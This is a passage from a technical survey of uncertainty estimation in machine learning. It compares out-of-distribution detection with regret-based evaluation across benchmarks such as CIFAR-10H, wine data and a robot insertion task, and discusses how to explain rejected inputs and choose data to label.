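Labels also make it possible to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) trains two classifiers to tell old examples from recent ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses both inputs and labels. If the second classifier does no better than the first, the relation has not changed, even if the inputs have changed a lot. If it does better, the relation has changed and the model needs retraining. The comparison is inconclusive when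 old and recent inputs barely overlap.

In simulated data, a detector that used only inputs detected shifted inputs within 1,000 examples but missed every change in the relation between inputs and labels. Oda's method detected all of those changes. On one type of data, a model was 60% accurate without retraining, while one retrained after each alarm was 86% accurate. However, the method has to wait for labels, so when they arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected the change 1,000 examples later.

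Solozobov puts the delay before the outcome is known at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Early signs of the outcome can shorten the wait. Sanderink found that checking forecasts of share returns against partly completed results gave a warning a median of 25 trading days sooner than a slower measure of past accuracy.

The simplest check is to label a small random sample of accepted inputs at regular intervals. Suppose a model normally makes errors on 5% of accepted inputs, and the team investigates whenever it finds at least 10 errors in a sample of 100. If the error rate stays at 5%, about 3% of samples will trigger an investigation. If it rises to 15%, about 94% will. A team that labels only rejected inputs, which have high scores, would miss errors that occur only among inputs with low scores.

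## Testing whether the score tracks the uncertainty

Labelling a sample of accepted inputs exposes errors only after a rule is in use. Before that, researchers usually check a score by measuring how well it detects inputs from another dataset.

### Detecting inputs from another dataset

The test checks whether unusual inputs get higher scores, usually with AUROC as the measure of success. This is nearly circular for an outlier score, because the score itself measures how unusual an input is. A high AUROC confirms that the formula works as intended, but it is weak evidence that predictions are worse where the score is high.

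Paplhám and colleagues use a theorem from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show which score would do best at this task. It is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ood}}$ is the density of OOD inputs and $p_{\text{id}}$ the density of familiar ones. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more OOD inputs.

Suppose inputs fall into three regions of equal size, which contain 80%, 15% and 5% of familiar inputs and 10%, 85% and 5% of OOD inputs. A team tolerates false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. A density score flags the third region because it has the fewest familiar inputs. This reaches the 5% limit and catches 5% of OOD inputs. The best detector instead flags inputs where the ratio of the OOD share to the familiar share is highest. The ratio is 0.125, 5.7 and 1 in the three regions, so the detector flags a third of the inputs in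 the second region. This also causes false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, but it catches 28% of OOD inputs.

The ratio doesn't depend on labels or loss, so a score could do this task perfectly and still be useless for finding errors. A score that ranked inputs perfectly by regret could also fail at the task.

The ratio also stays the same when the training set grows, whereas the uncertainty of a model that can learn the relation shrinks. With 1,000 training examples, an evenly mixed cell that holds 5% of the data contains 50 labels, and the formula for a cell gives a variance of 0.0047. With a million examples, the cell contains 50,000 labels and the variance is 0.000005. The best OOD score for an input in that cell is the same in both cases.

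Real data follow this pattern. Paplhám and colleagues trained a network on increasingly large random samples of CIFAR-10 and measured its regret under *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. Average regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 training images to 0.59 with 10,000.

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, a classifier's epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. The uncertainty does vanish for a model with a fixed set of parameters, or for inputs that the training source sometimes produces, but it remains for a Gaussian process with a short length scale in a region where the source never produces inputs.

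When Li and colleagues tested a linear layer, detection got worse with more data. Shrinkage alone would not lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Detection probably got worse because averaged class probabilities also reflect label noise, which does not shrink and so increasingly determines the order as the uncertainty from sparse data falls.

The test also penalises scores that correctly give ambiguous images high uncertainty. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several valid labels, so a classifier should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD images, scores based on class probabilities had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

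An AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of OOD inputs and rejects 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are OOD, only about 14% of the rejected inputs are OOD. The rule's value then depends largely on how good the predictions would have been for the other 86%.

### Five criteria on one curve

The one-dimensional regression problem of Paplhám and colleagues shows how far the criteria can diverge even when every quantity is known. Its inputs lie between 0.01 and 1, and three things change along that range:

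- The true curve oscillates quickly near the left end. It completes nearly five waves between 0.01 and 0.1, but less than one between 0.2 and 1.
- The noise variance is $4x^4 + 0.001$, so it rises from almost nothing on the left to 4 on the right.
- The density of training inputs rises in proportion to $x$, except around 0.4, where it drops to 2% of that height.

They fitted a model to 50 training examples and scored 1,500 evenly spaced queries by five criteria.

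| Purpose | Score of a query |
|---|---|
| Low total loss on accepted inputs | Noise variance plus squared error of the fitted curve |
| Low regret on accepted inputs | Squared error of the fitted curve |
| OOD detection | One over the density of training inputs |
| Learning most about the model's parameters from one new label | Rises with the ratio of the model's variance to the noise variance |
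| Improving predictions most with one new label | Expected fall in average loss after retraining |

Each criterion picks the 20% of queries with the highest scores. To compare two sets, Paplhám and colleagues divide the number of queries in both by the number in at least one, which gives the *Jaccard index*. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.11. The sets picked by total loss and by regret had an index of 0.26, so they shared about 41% of their queries. The set picked by total loss shared almost no queries with the OOD set or with either of the sets for labelling (an index of at most 0.01). No other pair had an index above 0.35, which means sharing about half the queries.

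The 41% is evidence against density scores as measures of uncertainty. The queries with the highest total loss lie at the noisy right end, where training inputs are densest. A substantial part of the regret therefore arose where density was highest, probably because noisy labels had pulled the fitted curve away from the true one.

The example is less convincing evidence against density scores at the left end, because variation is fast and data are sparse there. On average, fewer than one of the 50 training inputs falls below 0.1, so no method could have traced the waves from the data alone. A density score ranks the middle of the gap around 0.4 first, but it also correctly treats the left end as unusual. A version with many training inputs on the left would test more clearly whether density misses errors caused by fast variation.

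### Regret measured with repeated labels

Outside such constructed problems, the true distribution of labels is unknown, but labels from many people for the same image provide an estimate. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, the estimated probability of "cat" is 0.9. Paplhám and colleagues compared networks' predictions with these estimated probabilities to compute the regret for each image.

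They tested fourteen methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty. For each method, they rejected the most uncertain images first and plotted the average regret of the accepted images against coverage. They then normalised the area $a$ under this curve:

$$\frac{a_{\text{score}} - a_{\text{best}}}{a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{best}}$ is the area when the images are sorted by their true regret, and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the area for a random order. A perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets about 1.

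The methods' ranking by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection was almost unrelated to their ranking by regret under log loss. The rank correlation was 0.18 for similar images (CIFAR-100) and 0.04 for more distant ones (four other datasets). Random variation in training does not explain the mismatch, because the regret rankings from different training runs correlated at 0.93.

One method, NatPN, came last in all three rankings, which raises even these low correlations. Without it, the published ranks give correlations of −0.03 and −0.20. However, with only fourteen methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.53 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the results for CIFAR-10H do not rule out a moderate positive relation.

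The other datasets suggest that the relation between regret and OOD detection varies. The DCIC datasets contain images from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, each labeled by several people. The median correlation across five of them was 0.21, excluding three datasets whose regret rankings were too unstable. On APPA-REAL, where people guessed the ages of faces in photographs, the correlations were 0.64 for similar OOD images and 0.47 for distant ones.

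The APPA-REAL test also shows how a score can do well at OOD detection by reflecting where a picture came from. The similar OOD images were drawings, dolls and animals from a web collection, which have no human age. A linear classifier on the network's features separated them from APPA-REAL faces with an AUROC of 0.983. But it also separated ordinary photographs of human faces in the same web collection from APPA-REAL faces with an AUROC of 0.936, even though those faces have ages that people can estimate.

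One of the fourteen methods, DDU, uses feature density, so its results are directly relevant to outlier scores. On CIFAR-10H it came first or second at OOD detection and fifth by regret under log loss. On the DCIC datasets, with networks trained on the shares of human labels, it had the best average AUROC (0.921) but came fourteenth out of fifteen by regret. Its average normalised area was 0.949, barely better than a random order. On MiceBone, one of these datasets, its AUROC was 0.974 and its normalised area was 1.18, worse than random.

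Small training sets may partly explain this. One of the DCIC datasets has only about 250 images outside its test set, while the network computes 512 features, so any covariance matrix estimated from those images is poor. Images from other datasets may lie so far away that a score based on a poor matrix still detects them, even if it ranks the familiar images almost arbitrarily.

Ordinary confidence predicted regret surprisingly well on CIFAR-10H, where Paplhám and colleagues also ranked the images by each method's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, this estimate ordered the images by regret under log loss better than the epistemic estimate did. The exception was DDU, whose density score had a normalised area of 0.438, compared with 0.520 for the entropy of its class probabilities. Under 0/1 loss, the aleatoric estimate was better for all fourteen.

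On CIFAR-10H, networks made their largest avoidable errors mostly on images that people also found ambiguous. In such data, a measure of ambiguity also detects ignorance. Noise and ignorance are still different, though, and the measure may miss ignorance about an input far from all the training data.

### The choice of loss

The regret depends on the loss, and so does the ranking of methods. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and a two-class model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss, a squared loss for class probabilities. Under 0/1 loss it is zero, because the model still predicts the more likely class.

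On CIFAR-10H, method rankings by regret under any two of these losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. An evidential network came first under log loss, thirteenth under Brier loss and second under 0/1 loss. Agreement with OOD detection also varied, from 0.22 to 0.53 under the Brier and 0/1 losses.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) recommend deciding which predictions to reject by computing total uncertainty under the same loss that will measure the model's performance. For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, expected regret under log loss worked best in their tests, regardless of which loss the classifier's users care about.

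A bad model can also have a good normalised area. Under log loss, the evidential network had the best normalised area, 0.153, but its area before normalisation was 0.81, the largest of all fourteen (the smallest was 0.11). The network ordered its own errors well, but they were large. Areas before normalisation are therefore the better basis for choosing between complete systems.

The benchmark has other limits. With fifty labels, an estimated share of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the labelers may share a misperception. The measured regret includes errors from an unsuitable network or incomplete training, so a measure of data sparsity alone could not score perfectly. Paplhám and colleagues used one network architecture per dataset and in most cases three training runs.

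The regret test's most important limit for outlier scores is that it uses only familiar images. It measures whether a score ranks errors correctly on images from the same source as the training data, while an OOD test measures how the score treats images from elsewhere. A rule meant to reject pictures from a broken camera could do badly on the regret test and still be useful. To show this, its builder would have to measure what happens when the model predicts on those pictures.

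### Regret under a known distribution of functions

Wizgall and colleagues avoid estimating the true relation by constructing it. Their test works as follows:

1. Take the inputs of a real table of data and discard the labels.
2. Draw a true function at random from a known distribution over functions.
3. Compute new labels from that function and add noise with a known variance.
4. Condition the same distribution of functions on the training examples, and draw 1,000 functions that remain plausible.
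5. Train a model on the examples and compute its expected regret at each test input from those functions.
6. Measure the rank correlation between this regret and the model's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Under squared loss, the expected regret is

$$E(x) = v(x) + \big(\hat a(x) - m(x)\big)^2,$$

where $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ are the mean and variance of the plausible functions at $x$, and $\hat a(x)$ is the model's prediction. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the prediction equals $m(x)$ and only the variance remains. Other models have an additional error. If the plausible functions have mean 2 and variance 0.04, and the model predicts 2.5, its expected regret is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$. The variance accounts for only a seventh of it.

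The study tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, with ten repetitions of each. The tasks combined 13 datasets with three distributions of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of training data. The methods' correlations with expected regret ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The best methods were VLGP and SNGP-Het, both based on Gaussian processes. SNGP-Het reached 0.65. It applies a Gaussian process to a network's learned features and uses spectral normalisation to keep the network from collapsing distances between inputs. Deep kernel learning also applies a Gaussian process to learned features, but without that constraint, and reached 0.38.

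This is the best evidence so far that distance can track ignorance about predictions and not just unfamiliarity. However, the design somewhat favours distance. In a third of the tasks, the true function came from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and noise, where the variance of the plausible functions depends only on the positions of the inputs. The other tasks used sums of decision trees or small neural networks. Methods ranked better when the true function came from a distribution like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three kinds of function.

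Every method's estimates agreed better with the variance of the plausible functions than with the full expected regret, which means they largely missed the squared gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction. A plain outlier score has the same weakness because it does not use the model's prediction. The tests covered only regression, and the neural networks that generated functions were small, so larger ones could give different results.

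### Low regret by luck

Wizgall and colleagues also compared the estimates with the realised regret, the squared distance between the model's prediction and the function that generated the labels. The agreement was weak for every method. Weak agreement is partly unavoidable, because a model can be right by luck in a region where it has no data. Its realised regret there is zero, but nothing in the training set could have shown that the prediction was right.

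Suppose the prediction error at an input is normal with mean zero and variance $v$. The expected regret is $v$, but in about a quarter of cases the realised regret is less than a tenth of that. Now take two inputs with independent errors, one with an expected regret of 1 and the other with 4. The input with the higher expected regret has the lower realised regret with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.30.$$

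A perfect score would therefore appear to put such pairs in the wrong order 30% of the time. For pairs whose expected regrets differ by a factor of 100, the rate is about 6%.

Averaging over many inputs removes much of this luck, but only if the errors are independent, and errors within the same gap in the training data usually are not. If a fitted curve happens to pass close to the true one across the whole gap, all the predictions there are accurate, and a thousand test inputs in the gap provide little more evidence than one. A test should therefore cover several sparse regions or repeat the training with different samples.

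### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues used two datasets of chemical measurements to check whether OOD detection could replace their direct test. They trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic uncertainty to distinguish red wines from held-out white wines. They also computed two simple outlier scores and trained a classifier on examples of both red and white wines.

Red wines lie far from white ones on these measurements, so distance alone is enough to detect them. A later test removed this advantage by selecting red and white wines with matching Mahalanobis distances from the training data.

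| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to 10 nearest neighbours | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The fall to 0.537 for the Mahalanobis distance was expected, because the matching removes any difference in that distance. The nearest-neighbour distance also lost nearly all its power, although the matching did not use it. The trained classifier still reached 0.954, so the measurements contained enough information to separate the wines. Red wines had different combinations of measurements from white wines at the same Mahalanobis distance, and the reference Gaussian process was still more uncertain about the red wines.

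On all the wines, OOD detection and the direct test ranked the methods similarly. Wizgall and colleagues report a Kendall's $W$ of 0.89, equivalent for two rankings to a rank correlation of 0.78. After matching, $W$ fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, or a correlation between −0.02 and 0.28. The ensembles then detected red wine best, although VLGP and SNGP-Het tracked the expected regret among white wines far more closely.

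A builder could have used the same two datasets to support opposite conclusions about which method best measures ignorance. The result depends on whether the out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data mainly in distance or in some other way, and a builder rarely knows how future inputs will differ.

### Error by score band

Most builders have only one label per input and no known distribution of functions, so they can measure the total loss but not the regret. In the benchmark of Paplhám and colleagues, total loss was often an adequate substitute, since methods that ranked well by it usually ranked well by regret too. The rank correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10H and 0.92 for APPA-REAL, and its median across five DCIC datasets was 0.81. The rankings agreed less when most of the loss was noise. On one dataset of tree photographs, regret made up only 23% of the loss and the correlation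 was 0.25.

The simplest test is to sort held-out inputs into bands by outlier score and compare the average loss in each band. If the loss does not rise with the score, the score does not predict errors. If it does rise, the cause may still be noise rather than sparse training data, and more training data would not remove the noise.

A second model trained on a random half of the data helps to separate the two. Suppose the noise part of the loss is $A$ and the regret is $c/n$ for $n$ training examples, as it is for a straight line or a window of fixed width. The loss is then $A + c/n$ with all the data and $A + 2c/n$ with half of it, so the difference between the two losses equals the regret that remains with all the data. For example:

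| Score band | Loss, half the data | Loss, all the data | Estimated regret | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| Middle | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| High | 0.420 | 0.310 | 0.110 | 0.200 |

The total loss is highest in the middle band, but the regret rises steadily with the score. A builder who looked only at the total loss might wrongly discard this score.

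The assumption that regret halves when the data double is only approximate. It fits the growing CIFAR-10 samples fairly well, where the average regret was 2.19, 1.24 and 0.63 with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 images. But a network trained on 45,000 images with a different recipe still had a regret of 0.34, whereas extrapolating from 10,000 images would give about 0.13. The method misses regret that more data of the same kind would not remove, such as the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relation. Under 0/1 loss, regret often falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of examples. The regret left after doubling the data is then about 2.4 times the reduction from doubling.

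### Comparison with a confidence baseline

An outlier score should also be worth using alongside the model's own confidence. To check this, a builder plots a *risk–coverage curve* for each of the two, which shows the average loss on accepted inputs at each level of coverage. Confidence is a strong baseline. In the ImageNet tests of *probly*, rejecting inputs by the class probabilities of a single ordinary network was highly competitive with much more elaborate methods.

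Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 held-out inputs, and each rule rejects 200 inputs. Rejecting at random would remove about 20 errors and leave an error rate of 10%. If rejecting by outlier score removes 35 errors, the rate falls to 8.1%. If rejecting by confidence removes 60, the rate falls to 5%. In this example, the outlier score works better than random rejection but worse than confidence.

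The outlier score may still help find errors that confidence misses. To check, the builder can look only at the 800 inputs that the confidence rule accepts, which contain 40 errors. If the 80 with the highest outlier scores contain 12 of those errors, their error rate is 15%, compared with 3.9% for the other 720. Using both scores would then be better than using confidence alone. If those 80 contained about four errors, their error rate would be about the same as the 5% rate for all 800, and the outlier score would add nothing on this data.

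These curves are a poor measure of how well the score works in sparse regions, because held-out data from the usual source contain few inputs from them. If 1% of inputs lie in such regions, even a score that flagged every error there would barely change the curve. The builder therefore has to create a sparse region to test the score there.

### Withholding a region of the training data

Wizgall and colleagues created such regions in half of their tasks. They sorted the inputs by Mahalanobis distance from the mean, divided them into five groups of equal size, and left the outermost group out of the training data. They took more training inputs from the other four groups to keep the total the same. About a fifth of the test inputs then lay where the model had no examples. A builder with labelled data can adapt this design:

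1. Choose a region that contains at least a few hundred labelled inputs.
2. Set some of those inputs aside for testing.
3. Train a model without any examples from the region, then fit the outlier score and set the threshold on the same reduced data.
4. Train a control model after removing the same number of examples at random from the whole training set.
5. Compare both models' errors on the test inputs from the region.
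6. Record how many of these inputs the rule rejects, and the error rate on the ones it accepts.

The control model shows how much of the extra error comes from the missing region rather than from having fewer examples overall. Both models predict the same labels, so most of the noise cancels in the comparison.

Suppose that on 500 test inputs from the region, the model trained without that region's examples is wrong 22% of the time and the control model 7%, so the missing examples account for 15 percentage points of error. If the rule rejects 300 of the inputs and the model is wrong on 18 of the other 200, the error rate on accepted inputs is 9%. This is close to the control's rate, so the rule has removed most of the extra error. If the error rate on accepted inputs were still 22%, the score would have marked the region as unusual without distinguishing the bad predictions in it from the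 good ones.

The model trained without examples from the region might instead be wrong there only 8% of the time. In that case, its other training examples were enough to predict well in the region, and rejecting 300 inputs was mostly unnecessary.

Leaving the inputs with the highest outlier scores out of the training data guarantees that the score will be high for them, so it tests only whether the predictions get worse. Leaving out one hospital, chemical family or season also tests whether the score rises when it should. Testing several regions of each kind is better than testing one, because a model may get a single region right by luck.

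When the score uses a network's features, the builder has to retrain the whole network without the region. A network trained on those inputs may have learned features that separate them from the rest, which would make the score look better than it will be on new inputs. Retraining a pretrained network this way is usually impossible, so the builder should prefer regions that are unlikely to have been in its pretraining data.

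## What to do with a rejected input

When a rule rejects an input, the builder can pass the case to a person to handle, and can collect more data so that the model rejects fewer such inputs later. The right way to do either depends on why the rule rejected the input.

### What to tell the person

Suppose a model estimates a 55% chance that a tumour is malignant, and its training data include hundreds of similar tumours with mixed diagnoses. A doctor who sees only the same measurements can't do much better. The useful responses are to take another measurement or to choose the treatment by comparing the harm of the two possible errors.

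If the tumour is unlike any in the training data, the same 55% has no such support. The doctor should first check that the measurements are correct, then judge the case using knowledge the model lacks.

| | Several labels are plausible | The input is unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the person | The candidate labels, their probabilities and a similar example of each | Which values are unusual, and how far away the nearest training examples are |
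| Ask the person to check | Whether another measurement would separate the labels | Whether the input is faulty, and whether any of the labels applies |
| Collect for later | A new variable | Labels for similar inputs |

The model's prediction is best left out of the message about an unfamiliar input. The prediction can be confident but meaningless, as with the iris flowers, and a person who saw it might rely on it.

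*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to explanations of predictions. An explanation describes the model, so it is of little use where the model had hardly any data to learn from. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the method therefore reports the lack of data instead of an explanation. When classes are mixed, it shows the nearest training example with a different label, so the person can see what would have to change for the prediction to change. It lists the most important variables only when both kinds of uncertainty are low.

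In the tests, the nearest example with another label was closer when aleatoric uncertainty was high, and the lists of important variables were less stable under small changes to the input. These results support the choice of explanation but don't show that people who read the explanations make better decisions.

When a system rejects an outlier, its builder can usually report which measurements contributed most to the distance from the training data. Without that detail, Schuster argues, an explanation is always available but "not very informative", because it only refers to the distance. Suppose a patient's three independent blood measurements lie 0.5, 1 and 6 standard deviations from their means. The squared Mahalanobis distance is $0.25 + 1 + 36 = 37.25$, and the third measurement accounts for 97% of it. If that measurement is potassium, the laboratory can repeat the test, since a damaged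 blood sample also gives a high reading. If the variables are correlated, the builder can instead replace each value in turn with the one predicted from the others and compute how much the squared distance falls.

Such detail also helps the builder. Schuster gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs in summer that rejects a dog in the snow. If the message identifies the snow as the unusual part, the builder knows which photographs to add.

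### Suspended judgment

Schuster compares rejection with *suspension of judgment*, the philosophical term for taking a neutral position on a question. A person can have a positive reason to be neutral, such as knowing that a lottery is fair when asked whether a ticket will win. A person can also be neutral because they lack enough evidence to believe either answer, which Schuster, following the philosopher Zinke, calls a privative justification. Schuster classifies outlier rejection as positive, because being an outlier is itself a reason to abstain, and ambiguity rejection as privative, because the evidence for the classes conflicts.

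The classification could equally be reversed. Schuster's privative cases include having barely any evidence, as when a model is asked about a tumour in a region with no training data. An input in a region where half the labels are known to be red is much like a ticket in a fair lottery. Schuster's version works best when a dog-breed classifier is shown a cat, because there is a positive reason to refuse every label. The person who receives an unfamiliar input therefore has to find out whether no label applies, or whether one does but the model could not have learned which.

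An outlier test that runs before the classifier checks whether an input is similar enough to the training data, not which breed it shows. By Schuster's criteria, rejecting the input at this stage does not suspend judgment about the breed. The rejection is therefore not a sign that the breeds are equally likely, because the test never compared them.

Schuster prefers systems that learn to abstain while they learn to predict, for example through training that assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to abstaining. These systems can show which features of an input led them to abstain. Schuster describes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues in which a tenth of the training images were smudged and randomly labeled. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map highlighted the smudge as the reason.

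However, the network could learn this only because its training data contained many smudged images. Such a system isn't trained to abstain on an input unlike any in its training data, so it still needs a separate outlier test.

Wagner (2024) argues in *Committing to Indecision* that there are several ways of being neutral, which differ partly in how they relate to further inquiry. Rejections differ in this way too, since more labels help with unfamiliar inputs but not with truly ambiguous ones.

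### More data from the wrong place

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple counterexample:

- An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0.
- A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit $J$ to 0 or 1 before anyone collects data.
- Each label at $X = 0$ is a new coin toss that has nothing to do with $J$.
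- The label at $X = 1$ is always equal to $J$.

The model has to guess the label at $X = 1$, so its expected loss is 0.5 if each error has a loss of 1. Someone who knew $J$ would never be wrong, so all of this loss is regret rather than noise. A single label at $X = 1$ would reveal $J$ and reduce the regret to zero, whereas a million more labels at $X = 0$ would leave it at 0.5 because they contain no information about $J$.

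An outlier score works well here. The density of training inputs at $X = 1$ is zero no matter how many examples there are at $X = 0$, so the score at $X = 1$ stays high as long as the model has no training examples there.

Disagreement between trained networks can fail as a measure of uncertainty in the same situation. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many problems of this kind, with labels at $X = 1$ that differed from $J$ 10% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty, measured as the information that $J$ gives about the label, was 0.368 throughout. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, because all the networks learned to predict even odds and so no longer disagreed.

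The counterexample relies on labels at one input giving no information about the other. If the labels follow a straight line, distant labels do help. So whether more data from the usual source will help depends on what the builder can assume about how the regions are related.

### Rare overlap

Training data usually contain a few examples from a sparse region. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the training inputs are at $X = 1$. A training set of $n$ examples contains none of them with probability $(1-\eta)^n$, and the model then still has to guess. Its expected regret is

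$$0.5\,(1-\eta)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one useful example, the team needs about $3/\eta$ examples, where $\eta$ is the fraction of inputs at $X = 1$. This is about 300 examples if that fraction is one in 100, and about 30,000 if it is one in 10,000. In both cases, one label collected at $X = 1$ on purpose would be enough.

Young proves that the sample size also grows as $1/\eta$ when the labels at $X = 1$ are noisy. If they differ from $J$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the epistemic uncertainty stays above a quarter of its initial value as long as

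$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this holds for up to 781 examples. If the team collects labels only at $X = 1$, ten labels reduce the uncertainty from 0.368 to at most $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.006.

A rejection rule can find these inputs with little labelling. If one input in 1,000 comes from the sparse region, the team has to screen 1,000 unlabelled inputs on average to find one, but it only needs to label the one that the rule rejects. The people who handle rejected inputs already produce such labels, so the builder should store their answers for retraining. One label is enough in Young's example because only one bit is unknown, but a region where the correct label varies needs more.

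### What "reducible" means

Young uses the counterexample to argue that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts a common definition of it. Under log loss, the measure is the information that the unknown relation, here $J$, gives about the label. By this measure, all the uncertainty at $X = 1$ is epistemic. The definition says that epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data. By that definition, none of the uncertainty at $X = 1$ is epistemic, so all of it would have to be aleatoric, even though a single label can remove it.

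Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data from somewhere, but points out that the definition must then name the data source. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would reduce.

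The reply is a good defence of the concept, and Young acknowledges that few researchers would defend the literal definition. The contradiction also strictly holds only if the source never produces inputs from the region. If it produces them even rarely, enough data will remove the uncertainty. Defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true relation avoids the problem, because this definition doesn't mention data.

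Young's stronger point is that two common practices assume the usual source of data is the right one. Teams often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from that source, and researchers often validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. But a hospital that rarely sees children could double its records and still learn very little about children, while a small set of records from a children's hospital might be enough.

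More data from the usual source can increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Young simulated two kinds of function that behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but vary by different amounts outside that range. At an input of 4, the average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32. Total uncertainty cannot rise on average as data accumulate, so the aleatoric part must have fallen by at least as much.

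### Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling the inputs with the highest regret seems a natural way to improve a model, if regret measures what the model has failed to learn. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on seven of the DCIC image datasets, where repeated human labels allowed them to compute the true regret of every unlabelled image. They trained a network on a small labelled set, added the images with the highest regret in eight rounds, and retrained the network after each round.

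Choosing by true regret did no better than choosing at random on most of these datasets. When the networks were trained on the shares of human labels, average accuracy ranged from 2.8% below random choice to 1.4% above it. When they were trained on a single majority label per image, true regret did worse than random choice in every training run on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores such as the entropy of the class probabilities beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

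The explanation is that regret describes the current model's error at one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how much it improves the retrained model on all inputs. With $E^*(x', D)$ for the regret at $x'$ of a model trained on the data $D$, the best single input to label is the one with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[E^*(x', D) - E^*(x', D \cup \{(x,y)\})\big].$$

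In the cell model with a uniform prior and squared loss, an empty cell has an expected regret of 0.083, and its first label lowers this by 0.028 on average. A cell with 20 evenly split labels has an expected regret of 0.011, and one more label lowers it by about 0.0005 on average. A label in the empty cell therefore lowers the expected regret per input about 59 times as much. But if the fuller cell receives 100 times as many inputs, a label there lowers the average regret over all inputs more.

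Two other problems may have contributed on DCIC. The highest-regret images in a round can resemble each other, so many of their labels are redundant. These images are also often ambiguous to people, and a single majority label leaves that ambiguity out of the training data.

On APPA-REAL, where the model estimates how old people look in photographs, choosing by true regret led to a lower average error than random choice for all fourteen methods, with a median improvement of 2.8%. For an ensemble of networks, the error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with true regret, and 6.09 with the ensemble's own uncertainty estimate.

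Paplhám and colleagues do not determine why the results differ between the datasets. The reason may be that only a small final part of the APPA-REAL models was retrained, on features from a network that had already learned to estimate age. A label for one badly predicted face could then correct the predictions for many similar faces.

Feature density was a poor guide to which images to label in these tests. On APPA-REAL, choosing by DDU's density score gave an error of 6.41 years, compared with 6.32 for random choice with the same method. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 67.3% when DDU chose by density and 73.3% when it chose by the entropy of its class probabilities. DDU's earlier success at choosing digits came from a pool of mostly ambiguous images. In an ordinary pool, the images with the highest outlier scores may be so isolated that the model learns little about other images from their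 labels.

These tests measure accuracy averaged over inputs from the usual source. For a builder who needs reliable predictions in one sparse region, labels from that region are worth collecting even if average accuracy barely changes.

### Coverage of one region in a robot task

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested whether estimated uncertainty falls when the new data come from the region in question. A robot arm learned by trial and error to plug in a USB connector, while a separate network predicted the risk of an unsafe event, such as excessive force, and estimated its own epistemic uncertainty. They recorded 200 trajectories in a region where insertion tends to fail, trained the network on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, and tested each version on the same 50 other trajectories from the region. The estimated uncertainty fell with each increase in the number of training trajectories.

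This is what a measure of data-sparsity uncertainty should do, but any estimate that shrinks as the training set grows would easily pass the test. Shithil and Liu use evidential regression, in which the network outputs a number that acts as a count of supporting evidence. Young cites this method as one whose formula has that decline built in. A useful control would be to add 180 trajectories from a different region and check that the uncertainty in the original region stays high.

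The robot's performance is better evidence that the estimate was useful. A robot in motion can't wait for a person, so a rejected action triggers a second controller, trained on human demonstrations, that moves the arm back to a safer position. When only the predicted risk could trigger the second controller, three-hour training sessions averaged 32 unsafe events, and the final controller succeeded in 66% of attempts. When high uncertainty could also trigger it, the average fell to 15 and the success rate rose to 83%.
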